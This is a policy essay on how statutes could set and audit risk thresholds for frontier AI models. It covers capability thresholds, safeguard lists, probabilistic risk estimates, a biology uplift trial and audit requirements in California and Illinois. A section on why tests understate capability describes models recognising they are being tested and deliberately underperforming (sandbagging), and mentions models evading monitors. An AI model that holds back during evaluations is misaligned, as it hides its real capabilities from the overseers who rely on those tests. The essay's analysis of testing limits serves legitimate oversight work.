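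Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, drafted thresholds of this kind in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They propose that a model crosses the threshold for weapons of mass destruction when it is "substantially more useful" than baseline sources such as scientific literature and technical manuals. One of their tests for cyberattacks is whether a model can help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks. They set the thresholds below the point of severe harm to leave a margin for error, and for models whose weights anyone can download they suggest a threshold perhaps halfway to the level of a human expert. Some of the thresholds apply regardless of the developer's safeguards, because the researchers considered nearly all safeguards in early 2025 unreliable.

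The margin matters because a small study gives an imprecise estimate. Suppose the law allows a model to raise the success rate by up to 15 percentage points, and Larch measures an increase of 10 points, with a confidence interval of 2 to 18. The model passes if the legal test uses the measured increase but fails if it uses the upper end of the interval. Raman and colleagues say an interval that overlaps the threshold should lead to further testing with a larger sample. A statute should state which figure counts, because otherwise a developer could benefit from running a study too small to give a clear result.

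A developer can also evade a capability threshold by choosing a convenient baseline. If Larch compares each new model with the last one and finds a 10 percent improvement every time, no single release looks alarming, but after ten releases the model is about 2.6 times as capable. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that developers use several different baselines, including human performance, their own previous models and competitors' models. They warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk grows undetected. The words "without any AI model" in the sample clause would fix the baseline, but Larch could still test with unskilled participants or make little effort to draw out the model's full abilities.

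Even a test conducted honestly measures only part of the risk. The danger from a model also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself, so a threshold may be too strict in one field and too lax in another. Ziosi and colleagues still list tying such criteria to actual harms as an unsolved problem.

An early draft of California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, included a capability threshold. It would have let a developer claim an exemption from some duties by determining that its model had no "hazardous capability". The developer would have made that determination itself before training began, when it could not yet test the model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later proposed removing the exemption.

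### A minimum set of safeguards

A legislature that distrusts both kinds of measurement can require precautions instead. A clause might read, "A large frontier developer shall require two authorized employees to approve any copying of model weights, keep the ability to shut down every copy of a model under its control, and maintain safeguards against misuse that outside experts fail to defeat in 200 hours of attempts." Larch would prove compliance with access logs, a shutdown drill and the experts' report. An inspector could check the logs and the drill without a theory of how AI might cause a disaster.

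SB 1047 would have required developers to build in the ability to shut a model down. A July 2025 committee amendment added the subject to SB 53 but only required developers to disclose whether they had kept that ability, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) requires precautions in addition to setting numerical risk limits. Its inspectors expect a site to follow authoritative good practice regardless of the site's own risk estimate, so a company cannot use a low estimate to justify skipping basic precautions. This is a useful model for AI, where risk estimates are less reliable. However, a uniform list of precautions can demand too much of some companies. HSE gives the example of requiring furniture manufacturers to adopt the state-of-the-art technology that keeps medicine factories clinically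 clean.

Larch could also comply with the list without achieving its purpose, for example by installing a filter that blocks crude questions about nerve agents but fails when someone rephrases them. The 200-hour test in the sample clause is meant to prevent this, but Larch could hire mediocre experts or forbid them to use the methods most likely to succeed. Because the list sets no limit on risk, the same safeguards would satisfy it even if the next model were far more dangerous. A better statute would combine the list with capability thresholds, so that it required stronger safeguards as capabilities increased.

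### Unreasonable risk and reasonable care

A legislature can also set a general legal standard and leave the courts to apply it. California's *SB 1047* would have barred developers from releasing a model, or using it for anything other than training and evaluation, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would "cause or materially enable a critical harm". According to Inside Global Tech's summary, a separate clause would have required developers to take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards.

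The reasonable care clause would have required Larch to do what a sensible developer would have done in its position, which existing negligence law already requires. The release ban would have depended on how dangerous the model was. If Larch had taken every sensible precaution and its model was still unreasonably dangerous, Larch would have met the duty of care but could not have released the model.

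Courts have ways of deciding what such words require. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. Under this test, a safeguard that would remove a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of a $1 billion loss is worth installing if it costs less than $100,000 a year. Larch would have to show what it knew about the danger, which safeguards it considered, and why it rejected the ones it didn't use.

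A general standard is harder to evade by drafting a clever policy, and it can apply to new technology without an amendment. But Larch could hire experts to call its risk reasonable and point out that its competitors take no more precautions. A court would probably examine whether the risk was reasonable only after the release, perhaps after people had died. Until then, even a careful developer would not know exactly where the limit was.

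The Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) objects to strict standards for a model's "most basic functions." This is a weak objection to the release ban, which would have applied only where there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It is a stronger objection to the duties that SB 1047 would have placed on every covered model. The veto blocked the whole bill, including the release ban.

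New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, included a ban on unreasonable risk. It also required reasonable safety protocols, cybersecurity and safeguards, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. Governor Hochul signed the act, but the 2026 amendments removed the ban before the law took effect. Hochul complained about a lack of specificity, which is a real weakness of general standards. The legislature could have addressed this by defining "unreasonable" or letting an agency issue guidance, instead of removing the standard.

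### A limit that the developer sets and must justify

The mildest option lets the developer choose the maximum risk it will accept but makes it commit to that limit in advance. A statute might say: "Before testing a frontier model, a large frontier developer shall publish the greatest risk it will accept and its reasons, and shall not release the model if the assessed risk exceeds that level." Larch would have to justify its limit before it knew whether the model would meet it. Koessler and colleagues consider this one of the main benefits of risk thresholds, since companies have strong incentives to decide afterward that whatever risk they found is acceptable.

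The European Union comes closest to this approach in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The second draft, from December 2024 and quoted by Raman and colleagues, would have had developers state the conditions under which development and deployment "will not proceed" because of insufficient safeguards. The final code, published in July 2025, has signatories define measurable tiers for each major risk, mainly in terms of a model's capabilities, and justify why their use of those tiers keeps the risk acceptable. They must also add a safety margin to allow for flawed tests, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that people get around. Signatories cannot proceed unless they find the risks acceptable.

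The code therefore goes further than SB 53, which lets a developer describe its thresholds without justifying them. An earlier version of SB 53 was closer to the European approach. If releasing a model would pose a catastrophic risk, the developer would have had to publish its reasons for releasing it anyway, how it made the decision, and the limitations of its assessments. The enacted law does not require that explanation.

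If a law lets a company set its own risk threshold, the company can evade the law by setting a vague one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 4 percent for setting a risk tolerance, because the developer did not define "severe harm" and promised to bring risk to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level. The evaluation recommended stating a maximum for each kind of risk, ideally as a probability and an amount of harm. A company could follow that advice and still choose a probability of one in ten. Requiring the company to justify its number creates a minimum risk threshold only if someone outside the company can reject the justification.

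### Who sets the level and who can change it

Developers know the most about their models, but they also profit from a lenient threshold. Raman and colleagues cite a survey of AI experts in which between 51 and 78 percent agreed that third parties should set thresholds. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice. They also point out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about who might want to misuse them. Neither could estimate the risk well without the other's information.

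Standards bodies could help define tests and safeguards. However, Ziosi and colleagues note that most existing AI risk standards were written for narrower systems, and technical expertise does not entitle a committee to decide how many deaths the public should risk in exchange for better software. Standards bodies could instead propose thresholds and leave the decision to a regulator, much as happened with nuclear safety goals. According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission history, an advisory committee and several industry groups made early proposals, but the commission itself adopted the 1983 policy.

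For AI, the most defensible arrangement would be for the legislature to decide what size of harm to prevent and how much protection the public should have. An agency would turn those decisions into capability thresholds and safeguards, using tests from standards bodies and evidence from developers. Elected officials would then decide how much risk is acceptable without having to rewrite the statute whenever a test became obsolete.

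Some parts of the law would then need updating more often than others. A limit on deaths can stay the same for decades, but a list of safeguards may be outdated within a year. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that state legislatures can revise their laws fairly easily, but that Congress can take years even when members agree, so a federal law should let an agency make changes. The group also wants emergency powers for dangers that appear faster than an agency can write a standard. Starting in 2027, amendments to SB 1047 would have let a state body revise which models the bill covered, but this would not have changed how much risk a covered model was allowed to pose.

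An agency that can tighten a threshold could also loosen it under pressure from companies or a new administration. A legislature could make loosening harder than tightening, for instance by letting the agency tighten a threshold immediately but requiring it to publish evidence and take public comment before loosening one. The legislature could also forbid the agency from applying a looser threshold to a model that had already failed the old one.

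## How a model's risk could be measured against a threshold

To find out whether a model crosses a capability threshold, an agency can look at test results. If the threshold is a probability of disaster, someone has to estimate how often people would cause catastrophes with the model's help, without a record of past ones to count. Several groups have tried to build this estimate from smaller pieces, using methods from nuclear safety and finance.

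### Building the estimate

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how to manage AI risks, describes a way to measure a model's risk. An analyst chooses a scenario, breaks it into stages, and uses historical records to estimate the risk without AI. The analyst then picks test results relevant to each stage, asks experts how much a model with those results would help an attacker, and combines their answers.

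Suppose Larch wants to know how likely its model is to help someone carry out a biological attack that kills 50 or more people. All the numbers in this example are invented. Without AI, the attacker has a 50 percent chance of keeping the plan secret, a 5 percent chance of making the agent if that works, and a 20 percent chance of releasing it effectively if that works too. Multiplying these gives an attempt a 0.5 percent chance of success. If the model raises the chance of making the agent to 8 percent and the chance of releasing it effectively to 25 percent, the overall chance becomes 1 percent, so the model has added half a percentage point.

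Larch also needs to know how many people will try. Suppose there are 20 serious attempts a year worldwide and the attackers use Larch's model in 30 percent of them. The added risk is then:

20 × 0.30 × 0.005 = 0.03 catastrophes a year

An added risk of 0.03 catastrophes a year is about one every 33 years. If the legislature had adopted the British limit of one in 5,000 a year, or 0.0002, Larch's model would be at 150 times the limit. Even if Larch's filters and account bans stopped 99 percent of the added risk, the remaining 0.0003 catastrophes a year would be 1.5 times the limit, so Larch couldn't release the model.

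A tenfold reduction in one input would reverse that result. If the model adds 0.05 percentage points to each attempt instead of 0.5, the risk after safeguards is 0.15 times the limit and Larch passes. Larch would also pass with two serious attempts a year instead of 20, or if the safeguards let through 0.1 percent of the added risk instead of 1 percent. If one input were instead ten times higher, the risk would be 15 times the limit.

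A single figure doesn't show this sensitivity, so analysts ask each expert for a lowest and highest plausible value as well as a best guess. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer then draws a value for each input from those ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats the process thousands of times. Suppose each of Larch's first three inputs has a 90 percent range from a third of the best guess to three times it, and the errors are independent. The risk after safeguards then has a 90 percent range from about 0.2 to 10 times the limit. Larch has a little over a one-in-three chance of being below the limit, but the average simulated risk is nearly three times the limit because the highest results raise it. The average best predicts how often catastrophes would happen, but it also depends most on the experts' most alarming guesses.

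The analyst must also decide how finely to divide the path. Murray and colleagues note that small stages are easier to estimate and to match with a test, but that a detailed path leaves out other routes an attacker might take. To check whether an expert reviewer would notice bad inputs, they falsified three of the 12 probabilities in a cyberattack model, and the reviewer objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer in a field with far more data than bioterrorism.

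### Recent estimates and their spread

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a paper by SaferAI and researchers from other organizations, applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. The researchers tied their estimates to two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, one containing 40 hacking puzzles and the other 40 real software flaws. Experts estimated, for example, how likely a criminal gang would be to break into a company if the gang's AI could solve puzzles up to a certain difficulty. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. The work was so laborious that the nine covered only one scenario, ransomware against small businesses. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five imaginary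 experts.

The estimates implied that the best AI of the time increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. In the ransomware scenario, which both people and the AI estimated, the people gave larger increases, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. One human expert gave a value that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently because he or she had ignored the baseline. Murray and colleagues recommend the models for comparing risks and finding where experts disagree, but advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. That advice seems right, given that a tenfold difference decided Larch's case. They also acknowledge that their method handles rare, extreme losses poorly, and a law on catastrophic risk is about such losses.

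The choice of data can matter as much as the choice of expert. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to translate the companies' cyber thresholds into expected yearly damage. They multiplied the number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per attack, then adjusted for how the developer releases the model, since anyone can copy and alter downloadable weights. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. A model that increased cybercrime by 1 percent would add $5 billion of damage on the first figure and $166 million on the second, so the choice of figure could determine whether the model exceeds a $1 billion limit. Anterola and colleagues described their inputs as illustrative,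 and they concluded that the evidence on biological weapons was too thin to support a numerical minimum.

Others have estimated the biological risk anyway. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated how many people could engineer a virus to start an epidemic on their own, how many of them would try in a given year, how many the authorities would stop, how often an attack would cause an epidemic, and how many people would die. He then imagined an AI system that enabled another 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan the attack. In this scenario, the estimated number of people able to engineer a virus rose from 89,000 to 981,000. Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with unusually accurate prediction records, reviewed his report and gave their own figures. In a separate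 survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 general forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people.

| Estimate | Yearly chance of an epidemic, baseline | Yearly chance if AI reaches the stated abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti, lone attackers | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| His reviewers, lone attackers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
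| *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, median expert, any human cause | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The central estimates are all that such an AI would make an epidemic about five to seven times as likely. Their similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reviewers had read Righetti's report and everyone was working from the same sparse history. The top of Righetti's own range for the risk with AI is almost 90 times the bottom.

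Even without the imagined AI, all three central estimates exceed one in 5,000 (0.02 percent). A law that capped the total risk of an epidemic at that level would have forbidden releases even if AI added no risk, so a workable cap has to apply to the risk that a model adds. By the central estimates, AI without further safeguards would add 25 to 60 times the permitted risk. But these estimates cover the whole world and every developer's models, so a legislature would still have to decide how much of the permitted risk each company may add.

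The number of attempts is probably the least certain input. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) describes a method that gives each step in an AI's instructions a probability of success, multiplies the probabilities and weights the result by likely casualties. For the number of attempts a year, it uses 30, the number of mass murders in 2017. Righetti's central figures imply roughly one attempt a century by a lone attacker capable of engineering a virus, or one every 20 years with AI. The figures measure different things, since most mass murderers could not make a virus, but an analyst could defend starting from either and reach very different conclusions about a model's risk.

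### The biology trial

The inputs would be more credible if researchers could measure how much AI helps people. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the studies available at the time and found them nascent and often speculative. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment since then. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. The main test was whether participants could grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus as a stand-in for a dangerous one. They had no instructor and had to work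 out which materials to use.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed all three tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group to succeed. They calculated that, because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

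Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the AI group, 69 percent of participants grew cells successfully, compared with 55 percent in the other group, a difference just short of significance. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more AI users than other participants reached the step. Hong and colleagues also pooled the data and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. Pooling uses more of the data, but the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

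The trial is good evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models could turn most novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence about whether a model is below a strict legal limit. In Larch's case, half a percentage point of added success was enough to exceed the limit, and in a group of 77 people a single extra success changes the rate by 1.3 points. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 40,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 7.1 percent. The participants also never had to acquire materials secretly or combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, and developers have since replaced the models used in the trial.

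Even a clearer result would not translate directly into a probability of disaster. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement with AI, they would expect a human-caused outbreak to be twice as likely. It is plausible that risk would rise less than skill, because laboratory skill is only one of the obstacles. After seeing the actual result, most of them slightly lowered their forecasts of a large outbreak in 2028.

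### How developers decide whether a model has crossed a threshold

Before releasing a model, AI companies usually run tests and judge whether the results match a written description of a dangerous capability, rather than estimating a probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no probabilities in one developer's capability thresholds.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of such capability. OpenAI does not release a model at the "High" level until it considers the associated risks "sufficiently minimized", and at the "Critical" level it requires safeguards during development too. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. In August 2026, after strong results in preliminary tests, OpenAI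 announced that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for its upcoming model Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical. OpenAI had therefore restricted work on Astra for more than three weeks before confirming that the model had crossed the threshold.

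Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that the company could not rule out that the model would give a dangerous level of help with weapons, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards meant for that level.

Anthropic's 2026 system cards rely heavily on comparisons between models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model is no more capable than the company's most capable one. In June, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, since it did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. In July, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as comparable to Mythos 5 in AI research but "not close to substituting" for its scientists and engineers. Comparison is a sensible way to avoid repeating expensive tests, but if the company misjudged the stronger model, later verdicts that rely on the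 comparison could be wrong too. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 could help people make known biological and chemical weapons, a level it calls CB-1, but had not reached CB-2, which concerns new ones. It said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on the next version, Mythos 5.1, and found that the CB-2 verdict rested mostly on red-teaming, in which people try to get dangerous help from a model and judge what they receive. Expert judgment has become more important partly because models now get nearly everything right on many older tests. *Section 2*, a set of outside notes on the earlier Mythos Preview card, describes Anthropic as moving from pass-or-fail thresholds toward overall assessments of risk for this reason. The wording of a threshold can also change. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic's CB-2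 threshold used to refer to helping moderately resourced teams with expert support and now requires that a model can replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic called the change a clarification. It looks like a higher bar to an outsider, but the old wording was vague enough that Anthropic may be right.

OpenAI added precautions because it had doubts about Astra, while Anthropic had doubts about Mythos 5 and left it below CB-2. A statute could set one rule for uncertain cases by treating a threshold as crossed unless the developer can rule that out. This would better protect the public when tests are inconclusive, but it would also restrict some harmless models. It would restrict more of them as models improve and the tests become too easy to rule out dangerous capabilities.

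### Why tests can understate what a model can do

A test shows what a model did for a particular tester with particular tools and limited time. In the biology trial, the AI group had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of them never uploaded an image to the models. A determined attacker might spend months learning to get better answers, connect the model to specialized software, or remove the safeguards from downloaded weights. Developers try to anticipate this by testing without safeguards and giving the model good tools, but they can't test every method people will invent after the release.

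Scores also stop being informative near the top of the scale. If a model solves all 40 puzzles in a benchmark, the developer knows that it can solve puzzles at least that hard, but not how much further its ability goes.

A model may also recognize that it is being tested. Many tests look artificial, with a fictional company or a question that no customer would ask, and descriptions of published tests can end up in a model's training data. A model that detects these signs might refuse to answer or give a worse answer than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. This can happen without a plan to deceive, because training may have rewarded caution on such questions. The developer would then record that the model can't do something it can do in ordinary use. The problem is worse for tests of behavior, such as whether a model will try to evade its monitors, because good behavior in an obvious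 test is weak evidence of good behavior elsewhere.

Developers can disguise a test as ordinary work and compare the results with those of the undisguised test, or train the model briefly on similar tasks and see whether its score jumps. A large difference suggests that the model may have been holding back, but the lack of one doesn't prove that it was doing its best. Anthropic wrote that the "covert capabilities" it observed in Opus 5 did not reduce its confidence in its assessment relative to earlier models. This is limited reassurance because it doesn't establish how much confidence the earlier assessments deserved.

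Tests can also overstate risk. The models in the biology trial had done well on written biology benchmarks, but they did not significantly help novices finish the laboratory work. A regulator therefore cannot correct test results by adding the same safety margin to all of them.

### The case for avoiding a probability

Many people conclude that the law should not require a probability estimate. Supporters of capability thresholds can point out that a regulator can watch a model break into a test network, but nobody can observe how many terrorists there will be in the future. Automating AI research could cause harm in too many ways to model, so Anterola and colleagues propose leaving harm out of the calculation. They would instead measure how fast AI is improving and check whether a new model breaks the trend.

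SaferAI's researchers object that a capability threshold can't show whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. In Larch's case, stopping 99 percent of the added risk was inadequate and stopping 99.9 percent would have been enough, but a capability test would not have distinguished between the two. The objection is correct in principle. Defenders of capability thresholds reply that the 99 percent figure would itself be a guess, and that a company under pressure to release can adjust a guess more easily than a test result. On present evidence, their reply is stronger, because the published estimates help show which inputs matter but have ranges too wide to decide whether a particular model is legal.

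A safety case, the developer's argument that its model is safe enough, can use risk estimates as evidence but does not need to estimate the probability of every way the model could cause a disaster. If a model is plainly too weak to help with a weapon, showing that is enough. A stronger model needs a fuller argument, and Murray and colleagues note that high confidence in the conclusion requires extremely high confidence in every claim it depends on. If a case depends on ten independent claims and each is 95 percent certain, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60 percent. Defenders of safety cases can answer that a written argument at least lets a regulator see which claims to doubt.

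## How statutes have written the audit requirement

A regulator can challenge a developer's claims only if somebody outside the company has seen the evidence for them. Legislators have tried several times since 2024 to require an auditor to examine that evidence. California's legislature passed an audit requirement in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, and dropped a milder one from SB 53 a year later. Illinois enacted an audit requirement in July 2026. The European Union's code of practice calls for outside tests of the models themselves. California has since adopted two laws that regulate auditors but do not require any company to hire one.

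| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 draft (clause cut 2025) | Illinois SB 315 (enacted 2026) | EU code of practice (voluntary, 2025) | California AB 1405 and SB 813 (enacted 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Developers of models that took over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Large developers | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Nobody |
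| When | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | Yearly from 2028 | Before a model goes on the market, with exceptions | Auditors must register from 2029 |
| What the outsider checks | Compliance with the bill's safety duties, including its ban on unreasonable risk | Compliance with the developer's own protocol | Compliance with Section 10, including the developer's own framework | What the model can do | Controls needed to comply with state law |
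| Who qualifies | Auditors who follow best practice and, later, state rules | Independent auditors with compliance and technical expertise | Competent third parties with no financial interest in the developer | Independent evaluators with expertise in the risk | Registered auditors, some with an optional state designation |
| Who sees the report | The public sees a redacted copy, and the Attorney General can ask for the full text | The Attorney General sees a summary | The public and the state see redacted copies | The EU's AI Office | The client |

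The statutes differ most in what the third-party auditor checks. The audit can cover compliance, meaning whether the developer followed its own framework, or adequacy, meaning whether that framework is good enough to protect the public.

### SB 1047 and the clause cut from SB 53

SB 1047 would have required each covered developer to hire an outside auditor every year from January 1, 2026. The auditor would have checked whether the developer complied with the bill's section on safety duties, listed any failures, assessed the developer's internal controls and signed the report. A state agency would later have written binding rules for these audits.

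The audit checked compliance with a section that required developers to follow their safety protocols, banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to take reasonable care over safeguards. An auditor who found that Larch had followed its protocol perfectly would still have had to ask whether the release was unreasonably dangerous. The bill therefore made the auditor judge adequacy by including a safety standard among the requirements.

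That judgment would have been difficult because no court had decided what "unreasonable risk" meant for an AI model. Auditors paid by the developer would have had to decide first. Many would probably have answered easier questions instead, such as whether Larch had carried out a risk assessment and written down its reasons. Newsom's veto message did not object to the audits.

The clause in the July 2025 draft of SB 53 was weaker. From 2030, a large developer would have had to hire an auditor at least once a year to report whether it had substantially complied with its own safety protocol. The draft set no limit on risk, so the auditor would have had no external standard for judging the protocol itself. The late start would have given an auditing industry time to form but left several generations of models unaudited.

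One useful provision in the draft, which Illinois later left out, would have required the auditor to point out any part of the protocol too unclear for anyone to tell whether the developer had complied. An auditor would have had to report the kind of ambiguity that OpenAI cited in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI would have had a reason to fix it before the next release.

### What Illinois requires

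Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires a large frontier developer to have a framework and to hire an auditor each year. Both duties begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The first auditors will therefore examine promises that Illinois has only just made binding, although California has required the largest developers to have frameworks since 2026.

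The third party must perform "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10, which covers more than the framework. It also requires the developer to review the framework every year, publish transparency reports and send the state summaries of the risk from internal use. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor has to consider whether the developer has told the truth.

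The duty to report serious incidents to the state and the protections for whistleblowers come later in the act, outside Section 10. If Larch failed to report an incident, its auditor would have no express duty to look for the omission. The auditor might still come across it, because Larch must describe in its framework how it identifies and responds to incidents, and must follow that framework.

The auditor must have access to all "reasonably necessary" materials, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer published under the act. The developer may restrict how the auditor handles them. Larch could insist that the auditor read its files on Larch's premises, take no copies and make only limited notes. These restrictions protect secrets that could be dangerous if leaked, but they also make it harder for the auditor to recheck a finding after leaving. The act does not mention access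 to the model itself, so an auditor who wanted to rerun one of Larch's tests would have to argue that the model was among the necessary materials.

The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have real authority to carry out the framework. The auditor must name the people who did the work, disclose their conflicts of interest and explain the methods used. These disclosures make it easier for outsiders to spot a superficial audit.

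Illinois requires an audit firm to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models, but it does not license auditors. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

Under the Illinois act, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Both can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too. California's SB 1047 would have let that state's Attorney General ask for the full text. The Illinois rule is a serious weakness because the developer decides what counts as a trade secret or a security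 risk, so the officials who enforce the act may be unable to read the passage that matters. They could still try to get it in a lawsuit.

### What an auditor could say about an empty framework

Suppose Larch publishes a two-page framework. Under capability thresholds, Larch writes that it considers a catastrophe too unlikely to justify fixed thresholds and will use its judgment. Under outside assessment, it writes that it does not use third parties. It treats the other eight subjects the same way, then releases its next model after a short meeting.

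An auditor who arrived in 2028 could confirm that Larch had published the document, covered all ten subjects, reviewed it during the year and issued its transparency report on time. Since Larch had also made no promises that it could have broken, the auditor would probably have to conclude that it had "substantially complied" with Section 10.

The auditor could not list the lack of thresholds as a material deviation, because the act requires Larch to describe how it "approaches" thresholds, and Larch has done so. Section 10 uses the word "adequacy" only when it requires a developer to describe how it approaches reviewing the adequacy of its own safeguards. An auditor could check that Larch held the review it described, but could not overrule its conclusion. The act also asks for recommendations, but these concern ways to ensure compliance, and Larch already complies.

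The act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a determined auditor could argue that two pages of refusals contain no protocols and are not a framework. This is a good argument against a nearly blank document, but a much weaker one against a document with feeble protocols, such as a single automated test with a pass mark that every model reaches.

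The ban on misleading statements is more useful. If Larch called a catastrophe too unlikely to worry about, and its files showed that the model had guided a chemist through making a nerve agent in a test, the auditor could report that Larch had misled the public. But if Larch had never run the test, it would claim the good-faith exemption, so the rule could give a careless company a reason not to test its models.

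Professional standards might also help. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants tells its members to give an opinion only where the criteria are suitable, which roughly means relevant, complete and precise enough for different accountants to reach similar conclusions. SB 315 requires "generally accepted auditing standards" without naming any. An auditor who applied the accountants' rule might refuse to give an opinion on whether Larch had "used its judgment", but Larch could then look for a less strict auditor.

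Finally, the act lists what a report must include but does not forbid additions. The auditor could add a page explaining why Larch's framework would not protect anyone, but is not required to, and Larch chooses and pays the auditor.

### Compliance against adequacy

An audit limited to compliance can also make a careful company look worse than a careless one. Suppose Larch instead promises that outside experts will attack its safeguards for 200 hours, but the experts stop after 150. The auditor reports a material deviation. Larch's competitor promises no such test, runs none and gets a clean report. Someone who read only the published summaries would think the competitor was safer. Larch's lawyers might then advise the company to replace "200 hours" with "an appropriate period". Compliance audits could therefore make frameworks vaguer unless companies have some other reason to be specific.

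There are still good reasons to audit compliance. Whether the experts worked for 200 hours is a matter of fact, so two competent auditors should give the same answer, and the developer knows in advance what they will look for. An auditor who tests adequacy has to judge how much risk is acceptable, and a private firm has no obvious right to make that judgment for the public. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) also points out that there is little agreement about the key risks. Two careful auditors might reach different conclusions about the same company's adequacy because they had different opinions about bioterrorism.

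These arguments support giving the auditor a standard more than they support leaving adequacy out of the audit. If a statute required a safeguard, such as two-person approval for copying a model's weights, an auditor could check it as objectively as any promise in a company's framework, and the company could not delete the requirement before the audit. The legislature or an agency would decide what was adequate, and the auditor would only check whether the company had done it.

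Illinois could improve its audits before it agreed on such a standard. It could restore the idea from the SB 53 draft and require auditors to identify promises too vague to check. It could also ask them to report where a framework falls below common practice among other large developers. This comparison would at least keep the developer whose framework promises the least from getting the most favorable report, though it would not prove that a framework was safe, since the whole industry might be careless.

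### Outside tests in the European code

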